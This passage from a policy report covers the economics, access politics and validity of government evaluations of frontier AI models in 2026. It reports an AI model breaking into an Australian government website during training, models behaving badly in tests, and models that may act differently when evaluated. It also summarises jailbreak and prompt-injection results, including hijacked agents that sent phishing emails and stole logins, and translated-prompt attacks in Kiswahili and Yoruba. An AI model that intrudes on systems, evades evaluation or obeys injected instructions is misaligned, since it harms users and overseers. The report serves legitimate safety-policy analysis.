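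Subtracting the second sum from the first gives the saving:

(N − 1)(F + Km) − Nc

L drops out because every state pays it either way.

As an illustration, suppose there are ten states, with F at $20 million a year, K at 12 models, m at $0.5 million, L at $3 million and c at $1 million. F is about three times what Canada's institute seems to receive each year and less than a quarter of the British budget. The estimates above for repeated agent benchmarks, AISI's 71 cyber tasks and fifty very long tasks total about $340,000, so m would leave about $160,000 for the people who review the runs. Twelve models a year is a modest number, since companies can announce four in a month.

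Testing 12 models costs $6 million, so the common part is $26 million. Ten separate programmes cost 10 × (26 + 3) = $290 million. A pooled one costs 26 + 10 × (3 + 1) = $66 million, which saves $224 million. If the members share the common part equally, the bill for each state depends on the size of the pool as follows:

| States | Separate programmes, total | Pooled, total | Pooled, per state |
|---|---|---|---|
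| 2 | $58m | $34m | $17m |
| 5 | $145m | $46m | $9.2m |
| 10 | $290m | $66m | $6.6m |
| 20 | $580m | $106m | $5.3m |

Two states that form a pool save $12 million each. Expanding a pool from ten members to twenty saves each member only another $1.3 million, so a small pool of states that trust one another gets most of the savings.

The result does not depend much on c. In the ten-state example, pooling would cost more than testing separately only if each state spent more than $23.4 million on checking, nearly as much as the testing itself. Dropping the checks would reduce the total only from $66 million to $56 million, and every member would then have to trust the results without checking them. Chemical regulators accept test data from one another's countries for similar reasons. The formula assumes that one set of tests suits every state and that developers will give the pool access to their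 models, and either assumption could be wrong.

A separate national programme costs $29 million, which is more than either Brazil or India initially allocated. Brazil's $7 million would just cover a share in a ten-member pool. India's $2 million would not, because its local work and checks alone would cost $4 million. India's economy is large enough to support a bigger budget, so whether the cost is prohibitive depends on what its government is willing to spend.

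Spending on a test is duplicative if it produces evidence that somebody already has. Britain can afford to repeat a benchmark that an American institute ran the week before, but it may learn nothing new. Hugging Face describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay to run overlapping tests on overlapping models, then each publish a single score that nobody else can build on. It recommends that evaluators share the detailed record of each run in a common format. Hugging Face has an interest in this advice, since it hosts the repository for the format it recommends, but the reasoning is sound. Two tests of the same model can still produce different evidence, for example if one measures its hacking skill in English and the other tests its phishing messages in Kiswahili.

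Pooling or a subsidy can help with prohibitive costs. Publishing better records is often enough to reduce duplicative ones, and needs no new institution.

### When it is worth testing twice

Some duplication in testing is worth paying for, because testers make mistakes. If two assessors each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious fault, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is only 4 per cent.

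Assessors seldom err independently, however. If they use the same software, attended the same courses or rely on the same language model to grade answers, a fault that one misses will often escape the other. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the assessors always miss the same faults. The probability that both miss the fault is then:

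q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two assessors each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a problem (q) and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, both miss it 12 per cent of the time. Adding the second assessor lowers the risk of a miss by q(1 − q)(1 − ρ), so the benefit is half as large at a correlation of 0.5 as with independent misses, and zero at a correlation of 1.

The common programme in the worked example costs $26 million for 12 models, or about $2.2 million a model. If one model in twenty has a fault that would do $1 billion of damage, and finding the fault prevents the damage, a second, fully independent programme is worth 0.05 × 0.16 × $1 billion = $8 million a model, far more than it costs. At a correlation of 0.5 it is worth $4 million, still more than it costs, but at 0.9 it is worth only $0.8 million. A third independent programme would catch only faults that the first two both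 missed, and would be worth $1.6 million, less than it costs.

On these invented figures, ten states should pay for two shared programmes, which would bring their total to $92 million, less than a third of the cost of ten separate ones. A larger possible disaster would justify a third or fourth programme, but even a second would be wasteful for testing whether a chatbot labels its output properly.

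Nobody has measured q or ρ for AI assessors, but later testers have sometimes found what earlier ones missed. The clearest case is GPT-5, described above, where AISI's testers reported more than a dozen weaknesses that OpenAI had to fix even though it had tested the model itself. Kapoor and colleagues also noted that an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Anyone who relied on τ-bench scores alone could have taken a useless agent for a mediocre one. The same team later analysed its own records, found leaked data in one of the scaffolds it used for τ-bench, and removed the scaffold in December 2025. This suggests that the checks in c can be valuable even to a state that never runs a model, provided it has access to the records.

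These cases probably make replication look better than it is, since a second test that finds nothing new rarely gets much attention. A repeated result can also be less independent than it looks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a total of $46,000 for 242 agent runs, which Hugging Face describes as an independent reproduction of the $40,000 reported by Kapoor and colleagues. The 2026 paper attributes the difference to runs added to the leaderboard since their paper. The two totals seem to come largely from the same runs, so their agreement is poor evidence that either is right.

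Shared software poses a harder problem for a pool of states. A common platform such as AISI's Inspect makes it easier for institutes to compare results, but also to adopt the same settings. *Beyond Success Rate* used Inspect's budget option to stop any run that became too expensive and counted it as a failure. This is a reasonable way to control costs, but if ten institutes set the same low limit, all ten will underestimate the same model, and their agreement will make the error more convincing.

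AISI avoided much of this risk when it worked with the security company Irregular to study the effect of larger budgets in cyber tests. Each ran its own private tasks, and Irregular limited the number of steps its agents took while AISI limited the number of tokens. Both found that recent models solved more tasks with a larger budget. Because the two worked together, their errors were not wholly independent, but a flaw in one set of tasks could not have produced the result in the other.

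## How foreign companies and governments control access to models

Even an institute with its own staff, software and test designs can test only the models it is allowed to use. On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every run they completed, and that the newer model's median run cost $168. Almost any ministry could afford that. But the institute ran the models with their safeguards switched off, and OpenAI said it had supplied GPT-6.2 Astra before the public release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. If a ministry had run the same test with the same staff but an ordinary customer's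 account, the model would probably have refused the task.

No British law obliged OpenAI to share those versions. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, and the minister replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament). Asked six months later whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access as Google DeepMind, the government would not give "a running commentary" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Access therefore depends on companies' willingness to share, and outsiders have trouble seeing when that willingness weakens.

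### The American restrictions of June 2026

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit undiscovered flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 unnamed organisations so they could fix their own systems, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The British institute, reportedly the only foreign safety tester with access, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish its 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

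On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit their models to American agencies for 30 days before general release. The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the agencies see a model before any other "trusted partner" and that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers. A foreign government therefore cannot tell from public documents whether the order covers a particular model.

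A week later Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a model of similar power with stronger safeguards, for general use. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the British institute had tested both beforehand. One peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards before the launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister, whose answers appear in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said the government had used the findings to advise companies, but did not say whether Anthropic should have waited. Early access gave Britain a warning but no way to delay the launch.

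On 12 June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's foreign employees. RUSI attributes the order to national security concerns and a disagreement over a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) that adversaries might exploit. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans, to avoid difficulties in complying. On 26 June it said the government would let it supply Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the directive.

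OpenAI faced similar pressure. At the White House's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and called this a "short-term step", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Within a month, the American government had influenced who could use the newest models of two competing developers, once by legal order and once by request.

### Mythos 5.1 and the request to test first

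Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only to American organisations. The Financial Times then reported that the British institute had not received the model before launch, the first time this had happened with a major model. According to The Next Web, the newspaper also said that comparable American organisations did get access.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the British part of this account in a letter to the member of Parliament Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. The committee had been trying to meet the institute since July, and Byrne (2026) had complained about the delay on 7 September in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that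 the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

He also argued, according to Mint, that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to track what AI in general can do, since competing models tend to acquire similar skills within months. It is less useful for assessing a particular product, because tests of GPT-6 Astra cannot show whether the safeguards on an Anthropic model work.

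Anthropic has not publicly explained why it withheld the model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that the British institute could test Mythos 5, even though that model was also restricted to American organisations. Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations in August after its models behaved badly in tests, which might partly explain the decision. But a general pause would not explain why American testers got the model, if the Financial Times is right that they did.

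On 24 September Politico supplied a more likely explanation when it reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already said, when it announced Mythos 5.1, that it was working with the American government to widen access for domestic and international partners.

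Later accounts describe the request in stronger terms. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the White House blocked all testers outside the United States. Politico's word, "asked", is better supported, and British ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access. But Anthropic had received a binding order in June, with less than 90 minutes to comply according to one peer, so it may not have seen much difference between a request and an order.

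The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had relented after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. The next day Narayan said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he attributed the access to weeks of talks with the American government and the laboratories, including a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland and discussions at the United Nations. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express).

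The length of the interruption depends on the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it lasted 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days, counting from its release. It may have been longer, because Narayan did not say that the institute had received the model. The one model he named came from Google, which was not among the companies in Politico's report.

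The December results are better evidence that access resumed, at least for OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in November, after the dispute, and the institute had a version before the model's release. The institute had not yet published Zero Energy results for any other company, though it plans to test their models too, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). It is therefore less certain whether Anthropic has resumed sharing its most powerful models with Britain before release.

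### What other governments received

The European Union spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, but the export directive blocked it days later. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks. By then Anthropic had replaced that model with Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have, according to The Next Web. OpenAI had been quicker, deciding by early June to give the European Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

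Chatham House wrote on 3 June that the rest of the world was excluded from models of this kind. That left the governments of Japan, India, Canada and Australia with no reported route to Mythos, although some of the unnamed Glasswing organisations may be based in those countries. The scheme grew, and a blog post, *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026), puts it at 150 organisations in more than 15 countries by June, though the post is a weak source for this number.

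Glasswing members also get a different kind of access from the one government testers need. RUSI distinguishes between access for governments, for independent evaluators and for companies defending their own systems. If a bank in Tokyo uses Mythos to find vulnerabilities in its own software, that does not give the Japanese government an assessment of what the model could do to other organisations' software.

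Alliances did not help much either. Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes alliance, but the June directive applied to any foreign national. De Zoete's letter implies that neither country had Mythos 5.1 when it was released. At the G7 summit in June, governments tried to negotiate a scheme for "trusted partners", but RUSI found that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

An incident in Australia shows why a state might want access even to unreleased models. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that it emerged in September that an OpenAI model had broken into an Australian government health statistics website during training. The website's owners had no say in whether OpenAI trained the model or how the company contained it, and even a right to test models before release might have come too late to help them.

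### The American case for going first

A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons for the request: the companies are American, and the government wants to make sure American systems are secure before the companies share their models with partners. The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The second reason has some merit. A model that finds unknown flaws in common software gives its first users an advantage for a few weeks, whether they repair the flaws or exploit them. The American government has reportedly done both. Chatham House says that Anthropic engineers have helped the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. Each new tester also adds a place from which a model or its findings could leak. On 1 October, the British institute published a post about security changes to its evaluations and "the work that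 remains" (AISI).

But Britain and the United States mostly need to secure the same software. A flaw in a widely used operating system endangers hospitals in both countries, and an intruder can use an ally's network to reach an American one. Keeping a model secret also does little good if its developer cannot protect it. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, told The Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

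Going first also deprives the United States of useful testers. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, excluding the British institute until the American review is finished means relying on the weaker of the two when a developer can most easily fix a fault.

The official's claim about past policy is hard to reconcile with the record. The British institute tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release in June, and GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. American agencies may have gone first each time, but if so, the policy still allowed a British test before release, which it did not do for Mythos 5.1. The need to secure American systems explains a delay before 1 September better than one after it, because by then American organisations had the model and could start repairs.

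The order of testing matters because the time before a release is short. Suppose a developer leaves T days between finishing a model and releasing it, and American agencies have it to themselves for the first U days. A foreign institute then gets:

T − U

If the American review takes all 30 days in the executive order, the foreign institute has no time to test the model before launch. If the institute needs two weeks, as METR may for its own tests, the Americans must finish within 16 days or the developer must postpone its launch, which would help its competitors. The tests do not technically need to happen one after another, since two laboratories can query the same model at once. A short American head start would serve the stated purpose with little disadvantage to allies, but the reported request set no time limit.

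America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* expects the US government to use its national security powers over AI releases again. It also acknowledges a gap in those powers, because companies use their best models internally for months before outsiders learn of them. Neither release controls nor foreign pre-release testing covers the models during that period.

### Three routes to a model

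A state can get a model because the developer agrees to share it, because a law lets the state demand it, or because the developer has published its parameters. The routes differ in who can close them:

| Route | Who can close it | What the tester can examine | When testing can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | The developer or its government | Whatever the developer shares, sometimes without safeguards | Before release |
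| Legal power | The developer, by leaving the market, or its government | Whatever the law covers | Usually when the developer enters the market |
| Open weights | Nobody, once people have downloaded the model | Everything, including the internals | On publication |

Legal power seems the obvious remedy for Britain. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth", and he wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. A law could have helped with the complaint in the Lords by letting the institute delay Fable 5 until Anthropic repaired the safeguards.

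A European demand for access to Mythos 5 would not have overridden the American directive. The EU's AI Office could not have made one in June, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026. If it had already been able to use those powers and had done so, Anthropic would have had a European order to hand over the model and an American order not to. As an American company, it would almost certainly have obeyed the American order. The EU could then have fined Anthropic or shut it out of the European market, which would have given the EU bargaining power but no model to test. A smaller country would have less bargaining power, because a developer would lose little revenue by leaving its market.

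Legal power may also make developers less open. RUSI says that they are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company that shows the AI Office a fault may be giving evidence against itself, while the British institute gives advice. But under a published law, everybody can see what officials may ask for and on what grounds, and RUSI contrasts this with the classified American threshold. The best arrangement might combine an institute that advises companies with a legal power that another body holds in reserve, though no government has yet shown that companies would be as open with such an institute.

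A ministry does not need permission to use an open-weight model. Once it has downloaded the model, nobody in Washington or Beijing can take it back, and the ministry can remove the model's safeguards. An open letter that Willison quoted in August 2026 argues more generally that open models let a broad community find vulnerabilities that outsiders cannot detect in closed ones.

Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April, it put the model three to six months behind, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, and the AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months in cyber skills.

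Zero Energy shows how much models can improve in that time. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in limited form in June, failed the test every time, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, passed in every completed run. If the institute's estimate of the lag still held in December, the best open models then matched closed models from between May and August. A government that could test only open models would probably have concluded that its network was still secure, and it would have had no way to find out that it was wrong about what OpenAI's models could do.

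Testing open models also does not show how well a company's own safeguards work. Besides giving staff practice, open models are most useful for building tests and for estimating what criminals will be able to run on their own machines. They are better evidence than closed models for that estimate.

Only voluntary agreements have therefore given a foreign government the best closed models before release. RUSI cautions that tests at that stage cannot establish how much a model would add to a real operation, but only their results can still change the release. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expects this access to end. He called any British strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

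In 2026 Britain, the best-placed outsider, faced delay and uncertainty but did not lose access completely. It waited at least 40 days for one model and had to lobby for the others, yet it tested GPT-6 Astra before the dispute became public, Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October and GPT-6.2 Astra before its November release. Britain also had a laboratory that the companies valued, a minister who could press its case in Washington and a king willing to invite the developers to Scotland. A government with none of these advantages should expect to wait longer, and the EU's months of talks over Mythos are probably a better guide for it.

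## When a foreign assessment does not answer the domestic question

A government without access to a model can often read what another country's testers found. The British institute publishes much of its work, and the American one published detailed comparisons until June 2026. But Adan and colleagues distinguish an evaluation's technical quality from its "contextual validity", or how well it fits the setting where people will use the results. A careful test done in London or Washington may therefore be a poor fit for conditions in Lagos.

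### Missing harms and languages

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), an American test of social bias, gives a model short stories about two people and then asks, for example, which of them committed a crime. Often the story does not contain the answer, and a biased model picks the person the stereotype suggests instead of saying it cannot tell. According to Dias, BBQ covers age, disability, gender, nationality, physical appearance, race and ethnicity, religion, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation. It has no category for caste, a common ground for discrimination in India, so a model could get a perfect score and still assume that the thief was the man from the lower caste.

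Translating BBQ into Hindi would not alone have fixed this. Before translating the test, the Indian team mentioned above removed some of its question templates, changed others, added new ones and had annotators check that each made sense in India. Human translators then corrected the machine translations, and a language model graded the answers. Other Indian researchers wrote bias tests from scratch.

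*BabelSafe* (2026) extracts rules from 17 regional regulatory sources and uses them to write 51,000 examples for training and testing guardrails, the filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a model. The examples cover 13 language settings, counting Canadian French and the French of France separately. None of the languages is native to sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia, so a regulator in Nairobi or Delhi would have to repeat the process with its own statutes.

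Even tests of general knowledge favour some cultures. According to *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), 28 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a popular exam-style benchmark, depend on knowledge of a particular culture.

Most safety research has been in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a large and growing gap between English and other languages. The consequences were obvious in early models. Deng and colleagues (2024) gave a 2023 model 315 harmful prompts translated by people, and got unsafe answers to about 83 per cent of those in Kiswahili. Other researchers' translated attacks on GPT-4 succeeded 79 per cent of the time, according to *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025).

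Developers have since closed much of this gap, but not all of it. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, describe a 2026 replication by Marx and Dunaiski, who found that a single translated request now seldom gets a harmful answer. Conversations over several turns still produced harmful answers between 42 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the language. Translation quality explained most of the remaining difference among languages, so a test that uses poor machine translation may partly measure the translation rather than the model.

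Onuoha and colleagues then asked whether the data needed to find such weaknesses exists. They audited 21 resources in Hausa, Kiswahili and French, assessing each language in a dataset separately and checking the files as well as the papers. No dataset contained material on self-harm or sexual content that its creators had originally written in Hausa or Kiswahili. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok over sexual content. Total counts can also mislead. One Kiswahili dataset has 101,014 labelled items, but its creators assembled them from three collections already in the audit. Another project translated policy texts into both African languages by the same method. The translations scored about 93 out of 100 for quality in Kiswahili but 66 in Hausa, below the project's own threshold. Only one person graded each language in each dataset, so the grades are partly subjective, but the missing categories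 are easy to verify.

The Network's 2025 exercise on AI agents included 156 tasks in Kiswahili, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Onuoha and colleagues consider the work serious, but it did not cover hate speech, self-harm or sexual content. An official who took the exercise as a general test of AI safety in Kiswahili would be wrong about most of the harms that a broadcasting or child-protection law covers.

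Testing in the local language does not settle the question either. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models on 400 English prompts and their translations into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Most of the models refused less often in the two African languages, and attacks succeeded more often. The gap was wide for GPT-4o Mini in Yoruba but close to zero for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a regulator cannot correct English results by applying the same adjustment to every model. Some models looked safe only because they had not understood the request, and a later version that understands Yoruba better might comply.

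### A different version of the product

Foreign institutes often have good reason to test versions of a model that customers cannot buy. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to supply CAISI with models that have few or no guardrails, and Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. Britain's institute used similar versions in its hardest network tests. These tests measure what a model can do, but not how often the public version will refuse requests.

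The version of a model on sale may be safer or more dangerous than the version a foreign assessment tested. British testers found weaknesses in GPT-5 that OpenAI fixed before release, so anyone who read only the findings would have overestimated the risk to customers. But a local company can also put a well-tested model into a product that gives it access to patient records, replaces the developer's instructions and runs in a language the testers did not try.

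Companies also sell several models under similar names. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released in May 2026 by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent of a set of hacking challenges in April, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini solved 32 per cent. A ministry that read about "OpenAI's model" would need to know which one its hospitals had bought.

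The settings used in an assessment also affect what it can show. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented GPUs with the settings that DeepSeek recommends, after reproducing one of the company's published scores to rule out configuration errors. It did not examine the filters or data storage of DeepSeek's own app, which a member of the public in Jakarta is likely to use. CAISI also limited each agent to a million "weighted" tokens on the hacking challenges. AISI's estimates of cyber skill, described above, rose steeply when it raised its limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The two institutes count tokens differently, but CAISI's limit was probably low enough to understate what every model in the comparison could do. NIST notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of such choices.

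### The assessor's own interests

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China and to assess the state of international competition, the adoption of foreign AI and possible "malign foreign influence". These are reasonable concerns for the American government, but a Brazilian or Indonesian regulator might have started with different ones.

The first large result appeared on 30 September 2025 as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and reported that:

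- The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
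- That model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.
- One American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described this as proof that "American AI dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". American models are also foreign in Indonesia, however, so the same warning could apply to them there.

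The finding about hijacking should matter to any bank that builds an agent on a DeepSeek model, whatever Lutnick said about it. The finding about Communist Party narratives is less useful abroad. It may well be accurate, and people in Taiwan or the Philippines have good reason to care about it, but a neutral country would also want a measure of misleading claims that favour the American government, and NIST's findings don't include one.

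By the time CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, its methods were more open to inspection. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of the nine were not public, which made it harder for a developer to train on the answers. These are some of the scores:

| Benchmark | What the model does | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
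| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench, non-public | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |

DeepSeek had reported that its model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI put the lag at about eight months. The two could disagree so much because, as the table shows, DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matches its rivals on mathematics and science questions but falls well behind on puzzles and hacking. Committing to benchmarks in advance stops an evaluator from dropping the ones with inconvenient results, but not from choosing benchmarks on which one side was already likely to do badly.

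To combine the scores, CAISI assumed that each model i has a single level of ability, θᵢ, and each task j a single level of difficulty, δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is then:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Each additional 200 points on CAISI's published scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and that 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time. But the scale gives equal weight to cyber skill, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A health ministry that wants to know whether the model gives sound advice in Portuguese would learn very little from it.

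Other estimates of the Chinese lag are mostly shorter than CAISI's eight months. The British institute's figure for cyber skills was four to seven months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, and Claude Opus 5.5, and a Mozilla estimate of three to six months for open-weight models in general. Each organisation measured something slightly different, so a few months' disagreement is poor evidence of bias.

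CAISI also published a result that was awkward for American companies, which it probably would have left out if it wrote only what its government wanted to hear. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. The previous year's evaluation had found the American side cheaper.

CAISI's defenders in Washington value its comparisons as a way to keep American leadership in AI, which might worry a neutral reader. In a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), the Republican praised the centre for showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones, and presented this as part of the fight to keep that leadership. Critics are more concerned about who supervises the centre. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and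 that its staff answered to the White House, which raised concerns about its independence. It is hard to know whether a centre in that position would still publish a finding that a Chinese model was cheaper.

Congress has complained instead that tests may find too little. A joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". It lists near-frontier performance among the reasons American companies adopt these models, which seems at odds with Lutnick's claim that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". Lutnick was praising American products, while the committee wants the government to help build an American open-weight alternative. A foreign reader can use the measurements without accepting either conclusion.

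### Results that outsiders cannot check

If the House committee's best evidence is in its report's classified annex, a ministry in Nairobi cannot weigh it. American testing has also become more secretive. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the executive order on frontier models. CAISI continued to test models internally, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times. Analysts told the Journal that findings were unlikely to reach the public if security agencies took more control.

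Budd's letter, dated the same month, asked the officials to let CAISI publish where possible. By November CAISI still had not resumed publishing, according to ABC News. The government task force that tests AI for national security risks has not disclosed which benchmarks it will use. The administration has also declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

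Some secrecy is necessary to keep details from attackers, but it also hides the other problems described in this section. If an ally reports only that a model "poses acceptable risk", the recipient cannot tell which version the testers used, whether they tried any language except English, how large a token budget they allowed or how much risk they considered acceptable. How much risk to accept is a political judgement, and a country with old hospital computers and few security staff may reasonably refuse a risk that the United States accepts.

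Testers could safely disclose much of this, including the model's version, the test date, the languages tested, the state of the safeguards and the token limit. These details would not help anyone build a weapon, and they would let a foreign official judge whether the result applied to her country.

### Why an imperfect test usually beats none

Despite these problems, most governments would be foolish to ignore foreign assessments. A model that can break into a hospital network in Manchester can do the same in Manila if the two hospitals run the same software, and the attacker does not have to be in the Philippines. CEPA reports that governments, companies and researchers already depend on the British institute's evaluations, and few of them could have produced anything comparable in the week the institute took to publish its findings on Claude Mythos.

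A rough calculation shows how much a ministry gains. Let p be the probability that a model has a serious fault, and q the probability that a competent tester misses a fault of the kind the tests cover. Let a be the probability that a fault that matters in the ministry's country is of that kind. If the foreign institute finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the probability that the fault is there anyway is:

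p[1 − a(1 − q)] / [1 − pa(1 − q)]

Suppose p is 5 per cent and q is 20 per cent. If the foreign tests fully cover the domestic question, so that a is 1, a clean result lowers the risk to about 1 per cent. If a is 0.2, perhaps because the testers worked only in English, the risk falls only to 4.2 per cent, and if a is zero, it stays at 5 per cent. On these assumptions a clean result never increases the risk, but a ministry that takes a to be 1 when it is really 0.2 will think the risk is about a quarter of its true size, and may cancel the local test that would have found the fault. Aviation regulators made a comparable mistake with the Boeing 737 MAX when they relied on an American certificate.

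Evidence that a model can do something also applies more widely than evidence that it cannot. Once the British institute saw Mythos Preview complete a simulated attack on a company network, officials everywhere knew that the model had that skill. If it had failed, they would have had to ask whether it had too few tokens, too few attempts or poor tools. Likewise, a jailbreak that works in English is a problem in every country because anyone can copy it, but a model whose safeguards resist every attack in English may still fail against one in Hausa.

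### Sorting questions by whether the answers travel

Some findings therefore need only a quick check before another country uses them, while others are of almost no use abroad:

| Question | Does a foreign answer travel? | What the relying state should check |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model find and exploit flaws in common software? | Yes, especially if the answer is yes | The version, the token limit and the date |
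| Can it help an amateur make a biological weapon? | Mostly | Whether the safeguards were on, and whether results in English apply to local users |
| Can attackers hijack an agent built on it? | Mostly, for the same version | The local product's tools, permissions and instructions |
| Does it refuse dangerous requests? | Failures travel, but successes hold only for the languages and version tested | Local languages, including conversations over several turns |
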